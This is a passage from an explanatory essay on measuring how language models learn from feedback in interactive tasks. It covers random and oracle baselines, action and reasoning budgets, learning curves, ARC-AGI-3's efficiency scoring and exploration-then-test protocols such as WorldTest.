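*TextBandit* (2025) compared four small language models with random play and two standard algorithms. Thompson sampling chose the best option 51.1% of the time, UCB 47.6% and random play 31.8%. Qwen3-4B scored 89.2%, while the other three models scored between 25.4% and 37.5%. The paper takes Qwen3-4B's score as a sign of advanced learning. However, the larger Qwen3-8B reached only 37.5%, and a model that happened to favour the best option's name or position would also score very high. Running Qwen3-4B without feedback, or moving the best option, would distinguish these explanations.

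*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with search programs of a few lines each. In one task, the player uncovers rewards in a tree of 772 nodes, where some branches look promising early and then level off. The search program picks the next node at random, favoring nodes whose parent had a high reward. With 36 queries, it reached 94% of the maximum reward on average, while GPT-5 reached 58%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, so this is weak evidence about what current reasoning models can do.

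They also divided rewards by the maximum without subtracting a random baseline, which makes scores on another of their tasks hard to interpret. The player sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the setting meets. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four of the switches to be in particular positions. A random setting meets it one time in 16, so a player who tries 36 random settings will meet it at least once about 90% of the time. The score is the best result of the 36. On these figures, random guessing should average roughly 0.7. GPT-5 scored 0.68, which is 88% of the search program's score but would be around zero if normalised against the random baseline.

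### Models between random and optimal play

DeepMind built an unusually complete set of baselines for a richer game, *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021). The player dips stones into potions to change their appearance and value, then puts the valuable ones in a cauldron to score points. Each episode has ten trials. The stones and potions are new in each trial, but the hidden "chemistry", which determines what the potions do and what the stones are worth, stays the same throughout the episode. There are 167,424 possible chemistries.

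The ideal learner, which the paper calls an ideal observer, tracks every chemistry that fits what it has seen and searches for the actions that should earn the most by the end of the current trial. The oracle gets the chemistry at the start. The random player dips a stone into potions at random, but stops when the stone reaches its maximum value. Wang and colleagues compared these players with two agents, VMPO and IMPALA, they had trained by reinforcement learning over millions of episodes.

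| Player | Points per episode | Share of the oracle's points | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| VMPO | 156.2 | 54.1% | 7.4% |
| Random player | 145.7 | 50.5% | 0% |
| IMPALA | 140.2 | 48.6% | −3.9% |

In *Alchemy*, the ideal observer scores only about four points less than a player who knows the chemistry from the start, because a single trial usually reveals most of it. The true gap may be even smaller, since the ideal observer plans only to the end of the current trial. Planning over all ten trials would take too much computation. The gap is much larger in the button game, where the hidden information takes much longer to discover.

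The baselines also helped to show where VMPO failed. An ideal observer watching VMPO's actions could have worked out the chemistry. VMPO evidently did not, because it used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer. When the researchers gave VMPO the chemistry in a version of the game without graphics, its score came close to the ideal observer's, so it was evidently able to use that information.

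In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (2024), Sawyer, Ke and colleagues later gave a text version of *Alchemy* to language models. With the plainest prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored significantly higher than a random player with no memory. But no model improved significantly between the first trial and the last five, and Gemini already did well in the first trial. The paper reports scores as a share of the oracle's. If the random player gets about half the oracle's points, as in the original game, then a model that gets 60% of the oracle's points has a normalised score of about 19%.

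Sawyer and colleagues also used a simpler game, in which the player picks up objects until one gives a reward. In the easier version, a single hidden colour or shape determines which objects give the reward. The player had as many steps as an optimal player would need in the worst case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the optimal player, while a random player did much worse.

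Even so, this is weak evidence of learning from feedback. Every attempt before the first reward scores zero, and the best strategy is to keep choosing objects with a new colour and a new shape. A player could list these choices in advance and follow the list without looking at the results. The comparison with random play rules out careless repetition, but the evaluator would also need to compare the model with a fixed list of sensible choices.

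*ECHO* (2026) describes an environment that hides a string of *d* zeros and ones and reveals each new digit only if the agent has just played the previous one. An agent that copies each digit as it is revealed always uncovers the whole string. An agent that ignores the feedback, such as one that plays a fixed list of actions, has to guess and succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>1−*d*</sup>, which is below 1 in 1,000 for a string of 11 digits. A high score is therefore clear evidence that the agent used feedback, though copying is a very simple use of it.

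An evaluator who can't compute perfect play might use the model as its own oracle, telling it the hidden rules and treating its score as the ceiling. The most recent work, *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tested this with ten frontier models. In AlienCode, one of its two test worlds, models write programs in a small language whose manual is partly wrong. For instance, numbers change without warning, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The models run test programs over four rounds, then solve 70 new tasks.

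| GPT-5.6 Sol's score | AlienCode | AlienLogic |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring, best of three runs | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| After exploring, average of three runs | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Told the rules, no exploring | 69.5% | 95.7% |
| Told the rules after exploring | 91.9% | 97.6% |

A model that is told the rules is a true oracle only if it also plays optimally. If it makes mistakes in applying the rules, its score is not an upper bound. In AlienCode, Sol did better after discovering rules itself than after reading all of them, probably because exploring also gave it practice in using them. In AlienLogic, where models write formal proofs under altered rules, being told the rules worked much better than discovering them.

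### How to measure random play

An evaluator can work out the random score in the button game by hand, but a large game has too many possible sequences of moves for that. *ARC-AGI-3* measured the random score partly by having programs play the games at random for up to 50,000 steps and then for a million, and it required that they beat no level after the tutorial.

A million-step run of random play can miss rare wins. If an attempt takes about 100 steps, the run contains about 10,000 attempts. A level that random play wins on average once in 10,000 attempts would still have a 37% chance of passing with no wins recorded.

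The designers therefore also mapped the levels as graphs. Starting from the opening state, a program tries every valid action and adds a node for each new state it reaches. If two routes lead to the same state, it merges them. The chance *P*(*s*) that random play wins from state *s* is the average of the chances after each of its *n* valid actions:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} P(s_a)$$

Here *s*ₐ is the state that action *a* leads to, and *P* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Solving these equations together gives the chance of winning from the start. If a map is too large to complete, counting every unexplored state first as a loss and then as a win gives a lower and an upper bound on that chance.

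The designers set a limit of 1 random win in 10,000 attempts. The chance of a random win on the first level of the game ls20 is 1 in 355, about 28 times that limit, but the designers accepted lucky wins on tutorial levels.

The 2025 preview contest showed that random search could complete levels in some early games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) labels all four of the entries that completed the most levels "Smart Random". The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, more than 14,000 per completed level. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Another entry, a random player guided by a few rules, completed 11 levels, while no entry that used a language model completed more than five.

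The random player in the designers' checks learns nothing from its moves, so a game can pass those checks and still be easy for a program that remembers which actions had no effect. An evaluator who wants to rule out search needs such a program as a baseline. The score also rewards players who need few actions, so one entry that used a language model scored 8.04% after completing only five levels, while a search program that completed 13 scored 6.71%.

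### Uncertain and unstable baselines

For most interesting games, nobody knows the best possible score. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses an oracle as the ceiling where one exists and the strongest recorded solution otherwise. When the ceiling is a recorded solution, every model's normalised score falls if the evaluator adopts a new record.

A strong search program can also stand in for the optimum. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) set three conventional programs against language models in ten board games. On the paper's main performance measure, random play scored 0.8%, fixed rules of thumb 10.0%, and tree search 44.6%. The tree-search program could try out moves in the game's own simulator, so it did not have to learn the rules. That makes it closer to an oracle than to an ideal learner, although it is not optimal.

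*ARC-AGI-3* uses human play to estimate how many extra actions a player needs to explore and learn a game. For each level, it takes the fewest actions any first-time player used and subtracts the fewest needed by someone who fully understands the game. However, the fastest of several first-time players may also have been the luckiest.

Normalised scores become unstable when the oracle scores only slightly higher than random play. In the button game, luck moves the total of a single game by about 5 points in either direction, or 31 percentage points of normalised score. If the good button paid 45% of the time instead of 60%, the oracle would beat random play by only 4 points, and the same luck would move the normalised score by more than 120 percentage points. To reduce this error to 5 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 40 games with the 60% button and about 600 with the 45%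 button.

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can beat a random player on average. *SocialGym* (2026) rated models on the Elo scale and found that the median model was 205 points above a random player in hidden-role games, which corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. In a group of simple games that included rock-paper-scissors, its lead was only 10 points, or about a 51% win rate. Dividing by a gap that small would greatly exaggerate minor differences between models, and a few such games could dominate an average over many.

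Even a random baseline can be defined in several ways. Suppose a game in the ARC-AGI-3 format offers five keys and a click on any of 4,096 cells. A player that first picks evenly among the six kinds of action will press a key on five turns in six. A player that picks evenly among all 4,101 possible actions will press a key about once in 820 turns. In a game that depends on the keys, the first player might win some levels by chance while the second makes almost no progress.

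*DORA Explorer* points out that classical bandit algorithms choose directly among the valid actions, whereas a language model has to write its choice as text and can produce an invalid or malformed reply. A player that typed random characters would almost never make a valid move, so beating it would mean little. Random play over valid actions is a more useful baseline, but the comparison can understate how well a model chooses, because invalid replies lower the model's score. Suppose a model earns 0.52 points per valid press but loses 15% of its turns to invalid replies. It averages 0.442, almost exactly the random score of 0.44, although its valid presses show substantial learning. To separate poor choices from invalid replies, the evaluator can report the share of invalid replies and also run a random player that loses the same share of its turns, which would average 0.374.

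## How many actions and episodes should the model get?

The best score a learner can reach in the button game depends on how many presses it is allowed, which is one of several budgets the evaluator has to set.

| Budget | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per episode | 100 presses in one game | How much the model can find out, and how far it can get by blind trial |
| Episodes with a shared record | Ten games with the same good button | Whether one attempt can improve the next |
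| Repeated runs | The whole series 20 times, from scratch | How much luck moves the average |
| Reasoning tokens | 500 words or word fragments before each press | How much the model can work out from what it has seen |
| Context length | The text a model can take in at once | How much of the record it can still see |
| Money | The bill for all of the above | How large the other budgets can be |

When the model keeps its record across ten episodes, they produce one learning curve, not ten independent measurements, because a lucky discovery in the second episode can raise the score in all the later ones. To find out how much luck matters, the evaluator has to delete the record and run the whole series again.

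Giving the model more actions also means sending it more text. In the button experiment, the harness sends the model the whole record before each press. A game of 100 presses sends 4,950 lines of past results and a game of 500 sends 124,750, so five times as many presses need about 25 times as much text. Eventually the record no longer fits in the model's context, so the harness has to drop or summarise older results, and the model can't learn from results it no longer sees. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025), GPT-4 could be given only about 100 to 200 rounds of history in a related task. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one token per cell, 250 screens take up about a million tokens.

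Evaluators also have to decide which actions count toward the limit. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives an agent up to 100 steps to explore before it receives any task, then measures how much this helps. Qwen3-4B carries out the tasks for every agent, so differences between agents come from their exploration. But the baseline, Qwen3-4B with no prior exploration, gets up to 100 fewer steps in total, so a gain doesn't show that exploring first was the best use of those steps.

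### Too few actions, or too many

In a short game, a player has little time to benefit from what it learns, so one that hardly explores can score higher than one that explores thoroughly. Schmied and colleagues found this in a game with 20 buttons and 50 presses, where the two larger Gemma2 models lost less reward than UCB. UCB used 20 of its presses to try every button once. The Gemma2 models kept to the best of the few they had tried, and even the largest model tried only 45% of the buttons. The researchers call the models' lead an artefact of the short game, and consider 50 presses enough for five or ten buttons but not for 20.

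If the score depends on reaching a goal at least once, too many actions let a model succeed by chance, without learning. Random play wins the first level of the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20 in one attempt out of 355, and a single win is enough to pass the level. With 1,000 attempts, random play would pass 94% of the time. The button game avoids this problem because random pressing earns about 44 points per hundred presses however long the game lasts.

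An evaluator can look for a workable budget by running the baselines with several budgets before testing any model. A budget is workable if a simple learning algorithm makes most of its improvement within it and a search program still usually fails. If no budget meets both conditions, the environment needs to change.

### How noise hid GPT-4's failures

The 2024 experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues used old models, but it shows how quickly adding games and presses becomes expensive. Each press takes one call to the model, so an experiment needs as many calls as the number of games times the number of presses per game. Most games had 100 presses, and the researchers ran 10 or 20 games per prompt. A few longer experiments used 200 or 500 presses and 20 or 40 games. The total was about 200,000 calls to GPT-3.5 and 50,000 to GPT-4, which cost roughly ten times as much per call.

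Even so, total reward could not separate good players from bad ones. Over 100 presses, UCB's median was about 51 points and Greedy's was about 48. Chance payouts alone move a single game's total by about 5 points. Averaging ten games reduces that error to about 1.6 points, which is still more than half of the 3-point gap. The true uncertainty is larger, because a player that commits early earns about 60 points in some games and 40 in others.

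The researchers therefore looked for a sign of failure that they could detect in a few short games. They counted *suffix failures*, which in their main comparison were games where the player never pressed the good button in the second half. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had suffix failures in half of its ten games, about as often as Greedy, while UCB had them in only 2% of games. A player with UCB's failure rate would fail in at least half the games in only about one in a million sets of ten. Ten games were enough to show that GPT-4 explored much less reliably than UCB, even though GPT-4's median reward was slightly higher.

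Random pressing almost always passes this test, since the chance of missing the good button 50 times in a row is about 1 in 70,000. So the researchers also measured the share of presses that went to the least-used button, multiplied by five so that perfectly even pressing scores 1. UCB scored 0.18 and Thompson sampling 0.28. With two prompts that asked for a probability for each button, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures but scored 0.41 and 0.49, because it kept spreading its presses instead of concentrating on the better buttons.

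Only one GPT-4 prompt passed both tests. It included a hint to explore, the average payout of each button instead of a list of presses, and a request for step-by-step reasoning. In 40 games of 200 presses, this prompt led to suffix failures in 3% of games, compared with 12% for the same prompt with the full list. Reward was still a poor guide at that scale, since the prompt with more failures had the higher median reward, at about 53 points per hundred presses compared with 51.

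The failures did show up in reward over longer games. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 presses. In more than 60% of them, it pressed the good button a handful of times and then never returned to it. Its average reward was well below that of the standard algorithms.

*DORA Explorer*, for instance, still uses suffix failures as a measure. The measure is limited because the evaluator has to know which button is good, and because a player near the end of a short game may be right to stop exploring.

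### What newer models do

Harris and Slivkins, who had both worked on the 2024 experiment, later tested how well models read a record of results, separately from how well they explore. They gave models a ready-made record in which every button had been pressed the same number of times, and asked which button had the highest average. GPT-5 mini was right every time, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were often wrong and tended to do worse with longer records. Part of GPT-4's trouble in 2024 was therefore probably in reading the record. But the newer test did not require exploration, so GPT-5 mini might still stop trying new buttons too soon.

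GPT-5 seems to settle on one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two simulated colleagues, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B usually chose the same colleague in nearly every round, and it was often the worse one. The UCB algorithm divided its choices much more evenly. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models in several settings, but still far less than UCB.

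Fifty rounds are too few to draw a strong conclusion from this. Even a player that asked each colleague 25 questions would see the worse one give more correct answers about 20% of the time. Choosing the worse colleague in every round would yield only five fewer correct answers on average than always choosing the better one, so there is little to gain from exploring. The evidence about Qwen2.5-7B is stronger, because it often stayed with a colleague who was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time.

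Results look better when rewards have no noise. In *Semantic Bandits*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a normalised regret of 0.15 when choosing among three meaningless labels with fixed rewards, the same as UCB. A player that tries each option once and then keeps choosing the best would also score 0.15 over ten turns. That strategy is right when rewards are fixed, but the task doesn't test whether a model can learn from unreliable feedback.

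The most recent test uses noisy feedback and a fixed number of measurements. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. Each protein is a string of four letters, and only the top 7% work at all. Each measurement is off by about 7%, so a high one may be luck. A model can measure a new protein or re-test an old one, and at the end it picks one protein as the best.

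The models played on a generated set of values and on real data for two proteins, with the letters scrambled so that they could not rely on memory. The table shows results for the generated set and for one of the proteins, GB1. The best possible pick scores 8.76 on both. The simple rule tries small changes to its best protein so far and re-tests that protein a fixed number of times per round.

| Player | Re-tests, generated set | Final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick |
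|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the generated set, every model's pick was worse than the simple rule's. Measured from the starting protein's score of 6.87, the models achieved 40% to 47% of the possible improvement and the rule achieved 53%. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the rule, and the other four models did worse.

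Karim and Keon split the models' shortfalls into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best protein overall and the best one the model measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it picked. On the generated set, almost all of the shortfall for the three models that re-tested most was exploration loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the simple rule but often picked a protein because of a single reading that was high by chance.

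A larger budget would probably not have helped much for the models that re-tested the same proteins most often. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 used its 60 measurements on an average of 2.4 different proteins. But when Karim and Keon supplied a list of ten untried candidates each round, the final picks of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than three points higher. These models evidently repeated tests partly because they were no longer coming up with new candidates.

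### Learning from earlier episodes, or guessing again

More episodes give a model more chances to learn, but also more chances to succeed by luck. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.1, this is 65% after ten attempts. So a model that solves 65% of tasks within ten attempts may have learned nothing from its earlier attempts.

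The right control is the same model with the same number of attempts and no record of earlier ones. Song and colleagues ran this control on the Game of 24, and GPT-4.1 solved far fewer problems without the record.

Evaluators should run this control, not just calculate its result from the average success rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, which would predict that it solves 65% of the tasks in ten independent attempts, but it would actually solve only about 45%. A model that solved 55% with a record would fall short of the calculated figure even though the record had helped it.

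A record can also help without teaching the model any rules. If one code out of 100 opens a door, 50 independent guesses succeed about 40% of the time. A player that remembers failed codes and avoids repeating them succeeds 50% of the time. It has used the feedback only to rule out codes, and would have to start again at the next door.

The advantage is much larger when a failure shows what went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) studies when attempts that build on past failures can beat independent ones. It treats a solution as a series of steps and assumes that if all the steps so far are correct, the model has at least some minimum chance of getting the next one right. If a solution has ten steps and the chance at each step is 50%, an independent attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. But if each step has two options and every failure reveals the first wrong step, a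 player that corrects that step and keeps the ones before it needs at most 11 attempts.

### How to read a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the number of episodes. The figures below are for three imaginary models, each tested in many separate runs.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 5 | Episode 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the game: wins this episode | 80% | 80% | 80% |
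| Model that learns: wins this episode | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Model that guesses: wins this episode | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model that guesses: has won at least once so far | 10% | 41% | 65% |

A high, flat line suggests prior knowledge. It could also come from a model that learns the rules within its first episode, so the evaluator should also check performance within that episode. A rising line suggests learning if the line stays flat when the harness deletes the record. If later episodes are harder, as later levels usually are, the model may be learning even when the line is flat.

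The last row of the table describes a model whose play never changes, yet it looks almost exactly like learning. A best-so-far line never falls, so it keeps any gain that comes from luck. An evaluator who publishes one should show the average for each episode next to it.

An average can also hide differences between runs, which plotting each run separately would show. A smoothly rising average may come from runs that each jump from failure to success at a different point. In the button game, GPT-4 pressed the good button almost all the time in some games and almost never in others, so an average over those games doesn't describe any of them.

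### ARC-AGI-3's cut-off

*ARC-AGI-3* stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person, because testing a frontier model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The limit also disadvantages search programs like the winner of the 2025 preview contest, which needed far more actions than a person.

The designers say the cut-off hardly affects scores, because the score for a level is the human baseline's action count divided by the agent's, squared. If the baseline and the median are equal, an agent that finishes at the limit earns (1/5)², or 4%, of the credit for that level. A slower agent would have earned less, so it loses at most 4% by being stopped.

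The baseline can differ slightly from the usual median. When an even number of people finish a level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle action counts. If four people need 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions, the baseline is 50, while the usual median is 40. The limit is then 200 actions, and an agent that finishes on the 200th action earns (50/200)², or about 6%.

The cut-off could lower an agent's score much more on the levels that follow. An agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so if the cut-off ends the game, one that is slow to understand level 2 never reaches levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight in a five-level game. An agent that would need six times the human number of actions to work out the rules, and would then play efficiently, loses almost all its credit even though it would have learned. An evaluator could check how often this happens by letting a few runs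 continue past the limit.

This matters less for the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra rarely needed more actions than the median person when it used the better of its two harnesses.

### Should thinking be limited too?

ARC-AGI-3 does not count reasoning or tool calls as actions, so a model can think between moves for as long as its developer allows. But the testers asked human players to finish after about 20 minutes per game and stopped them at 30.

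There is a good argument for not limiting how much a model thinks. Thinking alone can't reveal which button gives the highest reward before anyone has pressed one, so an evaluation of how much feedback a model needs should limit actions instead. A tight limit on thinking can also make a model look unable to learn when it only lacked enough tokens to reason. This may have happened with the 32-token limit that Kwon and colleagues used in ScienceWorld.

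This argument fails if the model can get feedback while it thinks. A model with a copy of the game could try thousands of moves there and then play the winning sequence in a few actions. The evaluator should count moves in such a copy as actions, but not moves in a simulator that the model writes from what it has observed, because that simulator contains only what the model already knows or has learned.

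Thinking can change how a model explores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models and people on two games, using a formula for the probability of choosing option *k*:

$$P(k) \propto \exp\{\beta\,[Q_k + \varphi S_k]\}$$

*Q* is the option's estimated value and *S* is the uncertainty of that estimate. A high β means that the player chooses consistently, with little randomness. A high φ means that it deliberately tries options it knows little about. (The version in their main comparison also includes a bonus for repeating the last choice.)

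In a game with two options and ten rounds, more thinking raised φ in both o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's φ came close to the human level and o3-mini's exceeded it. In a 300-round game with four options whose values drifted, more thinking also raised φ, but φ stayed well below the human level. Zhang and colleagues ran only 15 of the longer games per setting, and both models are now old.

More recent results also suggest that extra thinking is not enough. In the protein task, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before one round, but it based its final pick on one reading in 78% of its runs on the generated set. When Karim and Keon switched reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements for re-tests.

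Thinking also costs money, even when it uses no actions. At 500 tokens per press, a game of 50 presses takes 25,000 tokens. An evaluator can hold the number of actions fixed, run the model at two or three levels of reasoning, and report the tokens next to the scores. If the score rises with more reasoning, the model may be making better use of the feedback or of what it already knew. The evaluator can tell which by running the same levels without feedback.

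## How should the grader be designed?

The *grader* is the procedure that turns what an agent did into a score. If it rewards the wrong thing, a sensible budget is of little use. A grader can check whether the agent succeeded, how many actions it needed, what it knows about the environment afterwards, or how well it does after the environment changes. The table shows how three models would do on each check in a game with hidden rules.

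| What the grader scores | Model that remembers the game | Model that searches or gets lucky | Model that learns from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | Passes | Passes, given enough attempts | Passes |
| Efficiency | Scores highest | Usually scores low | Scores in between |
| Knowledge of the environment | Passes if it remembers the rules | Usually fails | Passes |
| Performance after a rule changes | Fails at first | Has to search again | Recovers quickly |

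A grader that checks only final success can't tell the three models apart. Counting actions shows when a model is searching, because trying everything takes many actions. A lucky guess can look efficient once, but rarely over several levels. Questions about the rules can reveal that a model won without understanding the game. The evaluator has to change a rule to separate memory from learning, because a model that remembers the rules could also cope with a new layout or goal.

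### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 scores both success and efficiency. An agent's score for each level it finishes is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the agent used. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that uses 10 scores 100%, one that uses 20 scores 25%, and one that uses 100 scores 1%, although the benchmark's cut-off would normally stop it before then. An agent scores zero for a level it doesn't finish.

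The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the agent finishes the first *k*, with a score of *S*<sub>l</sub> on level *l*, its score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term caps the score at the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so an agent that finishes three levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If the baseline is 10 actions on each of those levels and the agent uses 10, 20 and 40, its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Its game score is then (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%.

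*ARC-AGI-3* uses five levels in its formula and examples but requires every game to have at least six. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%.

An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline can earn more than 100% for a level, up to a limit. The paper gives this limit in two ways that disagree. Its printed formula limits the ratio and then squares it, which makes the maximum 1.15², or 132%:

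$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The text puts the maximum at 115%, which would mean squaring first:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

ARC Prize's documentation also lists 1.15 as the maximum score for a level, so 115% is probably the rule in use. The difference matters because extra credit on some levels can make up for a poor result on another. If an agent earns the maximum of 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game, it needs 70% on the last level to reach 100% for the game, so it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on that level. If the maximum were 132%, it would need only 35.5% and could use 68% more.

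### Objections to the formula

The designers squared the ratio because an unsquared one would give half the credit to an agent that used twice as many actions as a person. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, defended the metric on Hacker News as a way to discount brute force, and noted that it follows SPL, a standard measure in robot navigation. However, SPL does not square its ratio, so it is a precedent for counting path length or actions but not for squaring the penalty.

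momom2 objects in a forum post that squaring punishes below-human play for no reason, and that the score is most informative near human level. The arithmetic supports the second point. An agent that improves from five times the baseline to four times gains about 2 percentage points on a level, while one that improves from 1.25 times the baseline to the baseline gains 36. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too close together to tell which had learned more.

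The standard prompt also tells models to win but doesn't tell them to use few actions. ARC Prize gave people the same information and paid them $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, which rewards saving time more than saving actions. A model that tests every key before it starts may therefore lose credit for behaviour that nobody told it to avoid.

The designers gave later levels more weight because an agent can sometimes win the early ones by luck. When Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 with a wrong theory, the win was worth at most 1/28 of the score for that seven-level game. The drawback is that an agent can learn a game's basic rules and get little credit, since finishing the first two of seven levels earns at most 3/28 of the score, or about 11%.

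The limit on level scores stops a single exploit from dominating. Without it, an agent that found a 2-action shortcut through a 20-action level would earn 10,000% for that level. But momom2 objects that the limits also prevent the benchmark from measuring superhuman play. GPT-6 Astra has already reached 99.9% on private games with one of its two harnesses, so a later model could hardly improve on that score even if it needed half as many actions.

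### Who sets the human baseline?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid comparing models with an outlier, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) reports that the baseline changed to the median player on 14 April, and that the limit on level scores rose from 100% to 115%.

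ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons. In at least one level, an uninformed early choice could make the lowest action count unreachable, however well the player did afterwards. With a baseline as strict as the second-best player, one unlucky choice could dominate the score. Under the old 100% limit, a player could also beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% for the game.

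The new baseline can greatly change the score on a single level. In the earlier example of four people who finish a level in 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions, the baseline rises from 30 to 50. An agent that needs 50 actions would have earned (30/50)², or 36%, under the old rule and earns 100% under the new one. ARC Prize says the net effect of both changes on overall scores is about half a percentage point.

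Both baselines leave out everyone who failed the level. In the 25 public games, people finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical successful player, not as well as a typical person. In bp35, only two of 14 people finished the last level, so the slower of the two sets that level's baseline.

momom2 estimates from the paper's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%, which suggests that a model scoring 60% could be doing about as well as an average person. momom2 also calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". That accusation goes too far, because ARC Prize published the scoring rule and claims only that at least two people finished each game.

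### Exploring first, then taking a test

An efficiency score does not show what an agent knows. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a protocol for testing this. The agent first explores an environment that gives no rewards. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop exploring. It then takes a scored test in a modified version of the environment. The agent knows the type of test from the start, but not the details.

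AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, each with three tests.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a partly hidden sequence and choose the missing part of the last screen from six options | 1 or 0 |
| Change detection | Act in a world where one rule changes partway through, and report when it changed | 1 for the right step or the one before, less for a later step, 0 for an earlier one |
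| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resetting | 1 or 0 |

These tests make blind search much less useful. An agent can't find the missing part of a picture by searching, although it can guess correctly one time in six. But the change-detection score gives too much credit for late answers. By the paper's formula, an agent that reports the change at twice the correct time still scores 0.71, and no late answer scores less than about 0.2. An agent that always waits a long time before reporting a change could therefore get some credit without knowing any rules.

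Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People outscored the models in every environment and on every type of test. However, the researchers set the human score for each problem at the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, rather than the average, because many participants seemed to make little effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, people therefore get full marks if five of the 20 pass, whereas each model had only one attempt.

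The people and the models also explored differently. People reset every environment at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. This works as a controlled experiment, because returning to the same starting point and changing one action shows what that action does. Waiting is also informative, since 25 of the environments visibly change even if the player does nothing.

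The paper also reports that resets and waiting made up 25% of people's actions and less than 7% of each model's. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers counted distinct actions. A model that clicks on many different cells will have a low percentage no matter how often it resets.

Better exploration might have raised the models' scores, but Warrier and colleagues note that they have only a correlation. An experimenter could check this by giving a model the record of a person's exploration and then testing the model without letting it explore. If its score rose to the human level, poor exploration was probably the main problem. Poor use of evidence may also have contributed, since the models sometimes noticed that the test contradicted a rule they had learned and relied on it anyway.

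The same experiment needs a run with no exploration, to measure prior knowledge. Fourteen of the worlds resemble known board or puzzle games, such as Nim, so a model may be able to predict what will happen in them without exploring.

### Recovering a hidden machine

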